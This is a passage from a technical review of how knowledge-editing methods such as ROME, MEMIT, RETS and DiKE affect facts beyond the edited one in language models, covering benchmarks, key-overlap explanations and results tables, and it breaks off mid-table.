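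Only the ratios between these divergences are informative, because the published values are around one millionth, which is too small to be the full sum in the formula. ROME reduced GPT-J's average Neighborhood Magnitude by about two percentage points, which alone implies an average divergence of at least 0.0002. The published figures may be averages over the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens instead of sums.

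Neighborhood KL compares the model's predictions about neighbouring subjects before and after the edit, so it needs no separate baseline. It can't distinguish a precise edit from a failed one, because both leave those predictions unchanged. It also doesn't show whether an answer became wrong, since a switch from "Paris" to "the French capital" raises the divergence too. It works best alongside efficacy and a count of changed answers.

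Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out another problem with comparing two answers. Suppose an edit changes someone's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the test asks about a colleague named Mike. After the model produces "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" become likely no matter who the question is about. A score averaged over all the words in an answer therefore partly reflects how predictable the name is, rather than what the model has stored about Mike.

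They also checked whether specificity scores improve, as good scores should, when MEMIT and related methods give more weight to old associations. The usual scores were only weakly related to that weight, while measures that compare the model's full predictions before and after an edit were much more closely related to it. Small differences between methods on the usual scores are therefore weak evidence that one method preserves more old associations than another.

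### Why random facts detect so little

Meng and colleagues also ran the older zsRE test, which uses randomly chosen unrelated facts, on GPT-2 XL. Accuracy on those facts was 24.2% before editing, 24.2% after ROME, 24.1% after MEND and 23.2% after fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning method had lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbours by nearly 38 points.

Key overlap explains the difference. Most overlaps are so small that an edit will rarely change the answer about a random subject. The low starting accuracy adds to the problem, since an edit cannot spoil an answer that was already wrong.

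The dataset's expected answers match those of newer models no better. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions and used another language model to judge whether its answers agreed with the dataset's. About 33% did. Among those, the expected wording was the model's top prediction in only 0.5% of cases, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

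A more lenient version of the score checks one token at a time and gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Llama-3 scored 40.6% on this version for questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% for those it had answered wrongly. If the score barely depends on whether the model knows a fact, it will also change little when the model loses that fact. This may be why Yu and colleagues' zsRE specificity figures for LLaMA-3-8B are mostly close to 30%, even for methods whose CounterFact scores are far apart.

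CounterFact has a milder form of the same mismatch, since models' answers about neighbours often differ from the dataset's. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) therefore uses the model's answer before the edit as the reference answer that the edit should preserve. By that standard, the reference answer for Millikan should be "astronomer".

### Are these the right neighbours?

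CounterFact chooses neighbours that share the edited subject's original answer, assuming that the model represents such subjects similarly. The comparison with zsRE partly supports this assumption, because edits affect these neighbours more than random facts. It doesn't show that these are the subjects edits are most likely to affect.

How much an edit affects another subject depends on that subject's key, not on its answer. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe an edit that changes the native language of the French film actress Danielle Darrieux to English. One of the neighbourhood prompts is about the philosopher Montesquieu, who also spoke French but otherwise has little in common with her. An Italian actress of the same period might well have a key closer to Darrieux's, but CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts for this edit would not include her, because her native language was not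 French.

Researchers can instead choose test facts by their similarity inside the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* does this with 30,319 facts. It compares facts that are close together in a knowledge graph, where links join related entities, with facts that have similar embeddings (vectors that represent their content). It measures the change in perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting a text.

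The study does not establish that similar embeddings identify the facts most vulnerable to an edit, because its results are inconsistent. After a single ROME edit, perplexity rose by 1.05 for the facts with the most similar embeddings and fell by 0.96 for facts with no chain of similarity to the edited one. Grouping facts by distance in the knowledge graph gave the reverse order, with a fall of 2.20 for direct neighbours and a rise of 4.69 for unconnected facts. These ROME results suggest that similarity is the better guide to which facts an edit harms. After a single MEMIT edit, however, similarity made almost no difference, with rises of 0.48 and 0.34, while the graph's direct neighbours did worse than its unconnected facts. The study also compares embeddings of whole facts, not the subject keys that ROME uses.

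In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured similarity using internal vectors closer to those the editing methods use. For each of 11,427 facts, they took the model's vector at the subject's last token, in the last of the layers thought to hold facts. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3, edits had little effect on facts whose similarity to the edited fact was below about 0.7, but the effects rose sharply above that level.

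Some facts have many neighbours by this standard. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 to 1,257 others, or 11% of the collection, whereas CounterFact would test ten. But part of this similarity may come from the wording. Many of the prompts name the relation before the subject, as in "The name of the country of citizenship of Kate Winslet is", so the vector at "Winslet" can reflect the relation as well as the subject.

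An edit can leave answers about a very similar subject almost unchanged. When Baser and colleagues changed Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, the probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only about 7%, despite a similarity of 0.88. They also edited the official language of the Italian Republic and list the effect on the Dutch Republic's official language as minimal. The similarity in that case was 0.93, but the probability of the right answer changed by a factor of eight, which is not obviously minimal.

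Their experiments can't show how often such damage occurs, because they deliberately sampled pairs of facts to cover the full range of effect sizes. Measuring the rate would require randomly sampling each edited subject's closest neighbours and counting the answers that changed.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tests facts at increasing distances from a target, but it studies unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge of a whole topic instead of changing one fact. It contains 352,961 questions on Wikipedia topics at varying distances from the biological subjects that the unlearning methods were supposed to remove. All eight methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The paper measures distance with a separate text-embedding model, so its results show that damage follows similarity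 of meaning, but not whether it follows similarity of keys.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the highest rate of damage, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. For each edit in Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, they built a set of facts that should stay the same, and counted those that GPT-J answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. The share was 65.92% for ROME and averaged 64.74% over five methods. It was higher when the facts' keys were closer to the edited key.

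This is far more than the 4-point drop in GPT-J's Neighborhood Score, partly because any change from a correct answer to a wrong one counts here, not just a change that favours the new object. The facts tested also include other attributes of the edited subject, such as the nationality of a footballer whose team was edited, so the 65.92% is not a rate for similar subjects alone.

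## Why does editing one attribute of a subject change its other attributes?

A single ROME edit leaves most answers about neighbouring subjects unchanged, but it often changes other answers about the edited subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL give Chinese as the footballer Lionel Messi's native language. When they then asked which club he played for, the model's answer changed from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

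### One vector for every question

Because a token can't attend to later tokens, the key at "Reus" is the same in "Marco Reus is a citizen of", "Marco Reus plays for" and "Marco Reus is married to". An edit to his citizenship therefore applies its whole change in output, $\delta = v_* - Wk_*$, to all three prompts. According to Liu and colleagues, this is why the edit damages his other attributes.

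Only the choice of $v_*$ can protect the subject's other attributes. The requirement $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes the output for the key $k_*$, so a different method of writing the pair into the matrix would not help. The choice of $v_*$ can help because the matrix $J$, which converts a push $\delta$ into changes in the answer scores, differs between questions. If $J_r$ is the matrix for relation $r$, then $J_r\delta$ must be large for the edited relation and close to zero for all the others.

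As an invented example, suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome by changing the three numbers in an output by $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$. This shifts the answer to the location question by $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ and the answer to the architect question by $\delta_2 + \delta_3$. The edit needs to shift the location answer by 10.

| Change $\delta$ | Shift in location | Shift in architect | Length of change |
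|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 0) | 10 | 5 | 7.1 |
| (6.7, 3.3, −3.3) | 10 | 0 | 8.2 |

Both changes alter the model's answer about the tower's location, but the second also preserves its answer about the architect and is only 15% longer. Gradient descent on the location question alone would find the first, because it moves only along the directions that affect the answer to that question. The output vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, which is enough to preserve many attributes at once, provided that the objective accounts for them.

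### What the "is a" penalty protects

ROME's objective has one term for this purpose, the penalty on changes in how the model completes a prompt such as "Marco Reus is a". For a candidate output $z$ at the last subject token, the full objective is

$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ and $P$ are the model's predictions with and without $z$, $p$ is the edit's prompt, $p'$ is the "is a" prompt, and the $x_j$ are random openings. Meng and colleagues give the penalty's weight $\lambda$ as 100.

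For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second term is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w \mid p')\,(u_w - \bar{u})^2$$

where $u_w$ is the change in the score of word $w$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average change, weighted by probability. Words that are likely after "Marco Reus is a", such as "German" or "professional", dominate this sum. The name of his wife is very unlikely there, so a change in its score adds almost nothing.

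The penalty also covers only the scores after "is a", and the model may compute those scores from different parts of the vector than it uses for questions about his club or his wife. In the invented example, if the scores after "is a" depend only on $\delta_3$, the change (5, 5, 0) incurs no penalty and still shifts the architect question by 5. A larger $\lambda$ would penalize changes to those scores more heavily, but it wouldn't add other questions to the objective.

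For some edits, the penalty opposes the intended change. If an edit changes Marco Reus's nationality to British, the model should stop continuing "Marco Reus is a" with "German", but the penalty discourages that change.

### How many attributes change

CounterFact has no questions about the edited subject's other attributes, so Liu and colleagues added some. They sorted the subjects into people, places, organisations and products, and wrote prompts for each group by hand, using relations that don't appear in CounterFact. Their measure, R-Specificity, is the share of these prompts on which the edited model still prefers its old answer $o_2$ to the edit's new object:

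$$P'(o_2) > P'(o^*)$$

The old answer is whatever the unedited model ranked first, so an unedited model scores 100 by construction.

After single ROME edits, the new object became more probable than the model's previous answer on 46% to 59% of the questions about the subject's other attributes. R-Specificity, the percentage of questions on which this did not happen, was 41.1 on GPT-2 XL, 48.5 on GPT-J and 53.6 on Llama-2-7B. The same edits hardly affected neighbouring subjects. Their score fell by 3% to 5% in relative terms, from 78.6 to 76.0 on GPT-2 XL, from 83.7 to 79.4 on GPT-J and from 81.2 to 77.4 on Llama-2.

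The difference is so large that the two kinds of damage probably have different causes, or at least the same cause at very different strengths. This pattern would occur if the overlap were 1 for other attributes and much smaller for most neighbours. But two features of the test complicate the comparison.

First, the model's old answer may have been wrong or low-confidence. For example, the unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Argentine". An edit can displace such a guess more easily than a well-established fact, which would make R-Specificity look worse.

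The second feature has the opposite effect. After the edit to Messi's language, the test compares only "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese" as the name of his club. The model could therefore pass even if it named Shanghai Shenhua, a Chinese club. R-Specificity detects when the new object itself appears as the answer about another attribute, but it can miss wrong answers that are only associated with that object.

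Other methods that edit at the last subject token have the same weakness. PMET is a relative of MEMIT that treats the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layer separately when it computes the new value. Liu and colleagues restricted it to a single layer for this comparison, and it scored 47.6 on GPT-2 XL and 55.6 on GPT-J. The extended version of *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports that MEMIT itself scored 61.3 on 1,000 GPT-2 XL edits. MEMIT succeeded on 79.5% of rephrased prompts, compared with 96.4% for ROME, so its edits may simply have been weaker.

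### Moving the edit to the end of the prompt

If shared keys cause this damage, an edit at a token where different questions have different keys should leave the subject's other attributes intact. It should instead affect other facts that share a key at that token. Liu and colleagues' method, RETS, can serve as a test of this. It applies ROME's procedure at the last relation token, such as "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of", and in a later layer (layer 36 instead of 18 in GPT-2 XL).

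At that token, the model has read both the subject and the relation, but the relation seems to dominate. Liu and colleagues converted the vectors there into word scores, using the step that normally produces the model's output. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the highest-scoring words at layer 35 of GPT-2 XL included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi", a range of languages and not just one that suited this person. Across 1,000 prompts, the share of words among the top 50 that fit the relation rose until about layer 36 and then levelled off, which is why they edited there.

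They tested RETS with and without an extra constraint to protect other subjects. The constraint adds the keys of 20,000 CounterFact prompts, taken at the last relation token, to the matrix $C$ in ROME's formula:

$$C \;\rightarrow\; C + K_rK_r^{T}$$

The key overlap then gives less weight to features that many of these prompts share, such as those for "is a native speaker of", and more to features that distinguish one subject from another.

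The table gives the results in percent.

| Model and method | Generality | Neighbouring subjects | Other attributes (R-Specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
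| ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 16.1 | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

Without the constraint, the edit damaged the other group of facts instead, as the shared-key explanation predicts. At the last relation token, questions with the same relation have similar keys, so editing Messi's native language also affects the model's answers about other people's native languages.

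The keys at the last relation token are similar but not identical across prompts about neighbouring subjects. *Relation Also Knows* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Because the keys differ, changing $C$ can partly separate them, and the constraint raised GPT-2 XL's score for neighbouring subjects from 35.1 to 68.6. Changing $C$ can't raise ROME's R-Specificity, because it has no effect on the overlap of two identical keys. This difference between the two positions is stronger evidence for the explanation than the high R-Specificity alone.

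On GPT-2 XL, the constraint lowered R-Specificity from 86.9 to 78.5. A likely reason is that it makes the edit depend more on features of the subject, which are also present in other questions about it. The constraint also lowered the fluency score there, which drops when text becomes repetitive, from 626 to 577.

RETS works less well than ROME on rephrased prompts for a related reason. ROME edits at the last token of the subject's name, where all rephrasings that begin with the name produce the same key. Its edit therefore affects them as reliably as it affects the subject's other attributes. RETS edits at the last relation token, where the key depends on the wording, and the keys of rephrased prompts had an average similarity of only 0.39. Keys of prompts about different subjects were more similar than that, so a RETS edit to Messi's native language can carry over more easily to someone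 else's native language than to a reworded question about Messi's.

The most obvious of the experiment's several confounds is that RETS changes the layer as well as the token. Liu and colleagues tested RETS in different layers on 50 prompts and compared it with ROME at the last subject token. RETS in the middle-to-late layers gave more balanced results than ROME in any layer. Scores for neighbouring subjects were even worse in some earlier layers, and they concluded that the layer was not a major factor. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but an earlier experiment by Meng and colleagues suggests the same. They tried ROME edits at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and found that editing at tokens after the subject gave poor generality, poor specificity or both.

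A second confound is that edits that carry over to fewer prompts do less damage of every kind. Constrained fine-tuning doesn't target the relation token, but it also scored far above ROME on R-Specificity (74.9 on GPT-2 XL), and it succeeded on fewer than half of the rephrased prompts. Some of RETS's improvement may likewise come from edits being tied more closely to the original wording. But that can't explain why RETS without the constraint did so much worse on neighbouring subjects, since a weaker edit would have affected them less too.

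The scores for RETS with the constraint may also be somewhat too high, because the 20,000 protected prompts come from the same dataset as the test.

### When the relation comes before the name

Many prompts, including some in CounterFact, put the relation before the subject, as in "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The key can then depend on the relation, so an edit might be able to change one attribute without changing the others.

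Results from FINE-KED suggest that it usually can't. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark to test other facts about the edited subject. In all its published examples, the relation comes before the subject. For instance, one edit changes the model's answer to "The name of the father of Mitch McConnell is", and the test prompt is "The name of the country of citizenship of Mitch McConnell". The benchmark has 3,085 such pairs, about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Relational locality is the share of test prompts for which the model's top answer is the correct original object.

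ROME lowered relational locality from 65.8% to 49.5% on GPT-2 XL, from 87.6% to 50.3% on GPT-J and from 80.9% to 53.0% on Llama-3-8B. Putting the relation first evidently doesn't separate the keys enough to protect the subject's other attributes. Some changed answers contained the new object. For example, after ROME edited Llama-3 to name "Amsterdam" as Oman's head of government, the model also gave Amsterdam as Oman's capital.

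Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the model makes little use of the relation while it processes the subject's name, even if it has already read the relation. This may be why editing one attribute changes others. Liu and colleagues added noise to the relation's tokens and then restored the original feed-forward and attention outputs one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token raised the right answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with 0.03 points for relation words before the name and 0.04 for the name's last token. But the last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, where any restored output directly affects the answer, so the contrast overstates how much more important that position is.

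A cleaner test would be to make one edit and then query the same unrelated attribute in both word orders. The results from FINE-KED and R-Specificity can't replace this test because the two benchmarks use different facts and different standards for a correct answer.

### Choosing a value that spares other attributes

If an edit applies the same change for every question about a subject, it can alter one answer without altering the others only if the model represents the subject's attributes in at least partly separate directions.

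*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one attribute of a subject can be changed without changing the others. In one example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" while the experimenter replaces part of its internal vector with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the answer becomes "Asia", that part of the vector affects the continent. The experimenter then makes the same replacement for "People in Paris speak". If the answer remains "French", the part that affects the continent is separate from the part that affects the language. The benchmark gives equal weight to changing the intended attribute and preserving the others when it scores methods, and it covers 3,552 cities and four other kinds of subject.

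Huang and colleagues caution that some attributes may not be fully separable. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so a model may not store the two separately. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analyzing the internals of language models, includes RAVEL's city questions. It reports that replacing the whole vector fails completely because this also changes the other attributes. A successful edit therefore has to change only part of the vector.

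ROME's objective doesn't specify which part of the subject's vector to change. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) studied the vector changes that editing methods compute by gradient descent, using 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. For each edit, they looked for two directions, one intended to raise the new object's score and the other to lower the old object's. On average, only 24% of the change, measured by squared length, lay in the plane of these two directions. Adding only that part to the model's vector gave the new object a probability of 0.67, while adding only the other 76% gave 0.59.

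Either part was enough to make the new answer likely, which means many different changes can produce the same edit. This leaves some room to design an editing method that does less damage. But the main specificity tests by Park and colleagues used neighbouring subjects, so they don't show whether the smaller change also leaves the edited subject's other attributes intact.

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of value more directly by creating ROME-C and MEMIT-C, variants of ROME and MEMIT that add three of the subject's other attributes to the objective. For the edit to McConnell's father, these were McConnell's wife, a position he had held and his place of birth. The test question was about a fourth attribute, his citizenship.

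On Llama-3, the extra terms raised ROME's relational locality from 53.0% to 62.3%, recovering a third of the loss. They recovered 29% on GPT-J and only 8% on GPT-2 XL. The edits worked as well as before. Some of the damage therefore comes from the particular value ROME uses and isn't an unavoidable result of the shared key. But protecting three attributes gives a fourth only limited protection.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DiKE, tries to protect all the other attributes without listing them. It first trains a small network to split the subject's vector $h_s$ into two parts, given a vector $h_r$ for the relation:

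$$z_{\text{rel}} = f(W_1h_s + W_2h_r), \qquad z_{\text{unrel}} = f(W_3h_s + W_4h_r)$$

The training has three aims. First, the model should still give the target fact when $z_{\text{rel}}$ replaces the subject's vector, and the subject's other facts when $z_{\text{unrel}}$ replaces it. Second, the two parts together should be enough to rebuild the original vector. Third, the two parts should differ from each other. Training takes two to four hours per model and is needed only once.

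To make an edit, DiKE adjusts only $z_{\text{rel}}$, rebuilds the subject's vector and derives the new value from it. It then modifies MEMIT's weight change to protect the unrelated part:

$$\Delta_{\text{DiKE}} = (W_3^{T}W_3 + I)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

The extra matrix shrinks the push in directions that affect $z_{\text{unrel}}$. If $W_3$ triples the length of vectors in some direction, the part of the push in that direction shrinks to a tenth, while any part that $W_3$ maps to zero is unchanged. Since the matrix acts on the output, it changes the push but not the share of it that each key receives. DiKE therefore has the same key overlaps as MEMIT, and any improvement must come from the value.

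FINE-KED divides its questions into three groups by how similar the tested relation is to the edited one, as rated by another language model. The table gives relational locality in percent.

| Method | GPT-J, low similarity | Medium | High | Llama-3, low similarity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.9 | 87.6 | 89.2 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| ROME | 53.5 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 56.8 | 50.7 | 47.8 |
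| ROME-C | 63.3 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 65.5 | 57.9 | 60.9 |
| MEMIT | 61.9 | 56.0 | 59.5 | 64.6 | 54.9 | 62.6 |
| MEMIT-C | 67.3 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 59.8 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 67.8 |
| DiKE | 72.0 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 65.3 | 72.4 |

DiKE lost fewer points on average than MEMIT: 16 versus 28 on GPT-J, 10 versus 19 on Llama-3, and 11 versus 16 on GPT-2 XL. AlphaEdit did worse than DiKE in every group. AlphaEdit's protection works through the keys, so it can't distinguish between two questions that share a key.

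ROME did more damage when the relations were more similar. On GPT-J, the loss was 33 points in the low-similarity group and 44 in the high-similarity group. MEMIT and DiKE did the most damage in the medium-similarity group on both models. One possible reason is that the similarity ratings don't reflect whether two questions take the same kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues' example of medium similarity is place of birth and place of death, which are both places, so a new answer to one would also fit the other. That isn't true of their high-similarity example, a country's head of state and its capital, because one is a person and the other is a city.

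Unlike RETS, DiKE protected other attributes without making edits less general. On CounterFact, it succeeded on 96.1% of rephrased prompts for GPT-J and 96.6% for Llama-3, slightly more than MEMIT. On Llama-3, relational locality dropped substantially when DiKE adjusted the whole subject vector instead of $z_{\text{rel}}$. Leaving out the extra matrix also did some harm, mainly in the medium and high groups.

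DiKE learns its split from examples, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether its advantage extends to facts whose subject and relation were both absent from the training set. On these facts, DiKE's relational locality in the high-similarity group was 72.2%, compared with 61.5% for MEMIT and 46.0% for ROME.

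## Does key overlap predict which facts are damaged?

If an edit applies its whole change to every question about its subject, two edits to the same subject should damage each other. Edits to different subjects should interfere less, and the interference should grow as their keys become more similar. Experiments largely confirm these predictions, but key overlap alone doesn't determine the damage. Facts that receive almost the same amount of change can be damaged at very different rates, and some facts can be damaged while others with identical keys are not.

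### Later edits that undo earlier ones

CounterFact is unsuitable for testing several edits to one subject, because its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects, so most have only one. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore used the YAGO knowledge base to build a benchmark called S²RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing). It has 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, with an average of 4.9 and a minimum of three per subject. For example, the edits to the 2012 film *Double Xposure* change its location from China to Głogów County, its year to 1910 and its running time from 6,300 seconds to 7,200.

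Duan and colleagues tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. They compared sets of edits about one subject with sets in which every edit had a different subject, and repeated each test 30 times with new edits. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Sharing a subject made little difference to fine-tuning, MEND and KN (which changes individual neurons). None of these three writes a value to a subject's key, so the result fits the shared-key explanation. However, they also did worse than the others to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

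Duan and colleagues checked whether later edits were undoing earlier ones by making a series of edits and then testing the first one again. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. They call this "related knowledge perturbation". It is bleed-over across relations in which the damaged fact came from an earlier edit.

The second edit doesn't erase the first. It starts from the output that the first edit left behind and adds its own push, so the output for the shared key becomes

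$$Wk + \delta_1 + \delta_2$$

The answer to the first question now depends on $J_{r_1}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$, where $J_{r_1}$ converts pushes into answer scores for the first relation. The first edit fails if $\delta_2$ shifts those scores far enough.

In another test, Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to make the same number of CounterFact edits to GPT-J with one, two or three facts per subject. Editing more facts per subject lowered success on both the original and the rephrased prompts. It didn't change the score for neighbouring subjects or the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so the extra interference stayed within the edited subjects.

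They also compared the keys directly. When two edits shared a subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. This agrees with the explanation, but the comparison has only two kinds of pair, and they may differ in more than their keys, since two facts about one film may also be related in meaning. A stronger test would vary the keys while keeping the subject the same.

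### One key, two values

Dong and colleagues came close to such a test with their made-up facts about John Smith. They measured how far apart the keys in a batch $B$ were by averaging the distance between every pair:

$$\text{AKD} = \frac{1}{\binom{|B|}{2}}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subset B}\lVert k_i - k_j\rVert$$

This distance depends on how the facts are worded. The average is 0 when the name comes first, as in "John Smith's father is Bob". When the relation comes first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob", the average is 10.5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If every fact is about a different person, the distance is about 26 with either wording.

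Dong and colleagues edited this model using batches with average distances between keys of about 0, 10 and 25. MEMIT's success rate fell more when the distance was smaller. The facts in the middle group are all about John Smith but have different keys, and MEMIT did better on them than on the group with identical keys, so the interference depends on the keys and not only on whether the facts concern the same person. The wording also differs between these two groups, which may account for some of the gap.

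On Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning succeeded on 73% of 100 facts about different people and 67% of the matching facts about John Smith, while MEMIT dropped from 99% to 38%. Fine-tuning's initial success rate was high enough to fall much further, so a low starting point doesn't explain its stability.

MEMIT's batch formula explains why success falls gradually as keys approach each other, and not only when they coincide. Take two edits whose whitened keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of $\rho$, and let $q = k^{T}C_0^{-1}k$. The changes that the two edits call for can be split into their average, which both facts need, and the difference between them. MEMIT delivers these fractions:

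$$\text{average: } \frac{q(1+\rho)}{1+q(1+\rho)}, \qquad \text{difference: } \frac{q(1-\rho)}{1+q(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose $q$ is 9. If the keys are at right angles, MEMIT delivers 90% of both the average and the difference. At a similarity of 0.9, it delivers 94% of the average but only 47% of the difference, so each fact gets much of the other's change. At a similarity of 1, it delivers none of the difference, so both facts get the same output. If ten facts share one key, each gets about a tenth of its own change and about a tenth of each of the other nine. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT's success on the John Smith facts had dropped below 50% by the time a batch contained ten of them.

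MEMIT-Merge, which uses one value for all the facts about a subject, kept success above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's had fallen to around 50%. This is good evidence that conflicting values were the main cause of the failures. MEMIT-Merge helped less in batches of 100. Even where merged edits worked, they often failed when the prompt was reworded. Across four models, they succeeded on 32% to 44% of reworded prompts about John Smith, compared with 77% to 91% when each fact had its own subject.

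In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) investigated why merged values are so fragile, using Qwen2.5-7B and 200 samples from S²RKE. They added random noise to each value until the edit stopped working. This took noise of length 93 on average for single-fact values, but only 23 for merged values. Rephrasing the prompt as a question or an instruction shifted the edit's contribution to the output by about 26, slightly more than the merged values' limit. The comparison is rough because random noise and rephrasing disturb the edit in different ways, but it suggests why the edits failed on reworded prompts.

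Liu and colleagues also found that edits to different relations of one subject pull its value in nearly perpendicular directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.04 and 0.08. A small push for one edit should therefore barely affect the others. This is compatible with bleed-over across relations, because the pushes that edits make are not small. Liu and colleagues also measured only the directions that raise each edit's new answer, not whether a push for one relation lowers the old answer for another.

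### Similar keys and damage in models trained on real text

Key overlap varies between different pairs of subjects, so any rise in damage with overlap should be visible. Huang and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J did more damage when the preserved facts' keys were closer to the edited key. They found an even clearer trend with the density of the preserved keys, meaning how tightly those keys cluster around their own average. They ranked the edits by each measure and compared three groups of equal size.

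Both trends may partly reflect how many of the preserved facts are about the edited subject. Such facts have nearly the same key as the edited fact and as each other, so a group made up mostly of them would be both close to the edited fact and dense. Isolating the effect of similarity between subjects would require leaving these facts out.

For 1,000 pairs of facts per model, Baser and colleagues compared how similar the two subjects' internal vectors were before an edit with the damage afterwards. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and damage was 0.70 to 0.85 when they measured damage by the change in the right answer's log-probability, and 0.80 to 0.92 when they used the change in all the model's output scores.

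These correlations probably overstate how well similarity would predict damage in practice, because Baser and colleagues' sample covers the full range of effect sizes, whereas most randomly chosen pairs would show almost no effect and would be hard to rank. For Llama-3, the correlations are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results but 0.62 to 0.71 in a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs. Damage also varied more among highly similar pairs, so high similarity predicted damage less reliably than low similarity did.

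Both groups also tried gradient similarity, which measures whether the same weight changes would make two facts more probable. For one matrix and one token, a fact's gradient is $gk^{T}$, where $g$ is the direction in the matrix's output that most raises the probability of the fact's answer. The similarity between two facts' gradients is therefore a product:

$$\cos(gk^{T},\, g'k'^{T}) = \cos(g, g')\,\cos(k, k')$$

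This predicted damage less well than the keys alone, even though $g$ also reflects how the later layers use the output. Baser and colleagues, who used the gradients of the whole model, found correlations of only 0.31 to 0.69, and Huang and colleagues found a weaker link to damage than key similarity had. One likely reason is that $g$ describes how to strengthen the old answer, while an edit pushes towards a new one. Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes.

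### Models trained on artificial facts

Researchers can't control how many facts a model learns about each subject from real text, or how similar those facts are. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by inventing all the facts. They generated graphs of 200 entities joined by 50 kinds of relation, then trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers to recall the facts in those graphs.

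The experiments used two kinds of graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of entities is equally likely to be linked, so entities have roughly similar numbers of links. In a Barabási–Albert graph, a few entities have many links and most have few, which is closer to how real-world facts are distributed.

Each training text is three tokens long: a subject, a relation and an object. Every entity and relation has five interchangeable names, each a single token. The models saw only 20% of the possible wordings during training but answered about 99% or more of all of them correctly, so they had learned which names refer to the same entity or relation.

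Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME to edit facts in the first feed-forward layer, which had mattered most in their tracing experiments. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's top answer was correct. The correct answer is the new object in the first two numeric columns and the original object in the last two.

| Graph and layers | Edited fact | Edited fact, relation reworded | Other facts, same subject | Other facts, same relation |
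|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 6 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 57.2 | 99.96 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 12 | 99.1 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 99.75 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 24 | 99.7 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 99.05 |
| Barabási–Albert, 6 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 47.6 | 99.86 |
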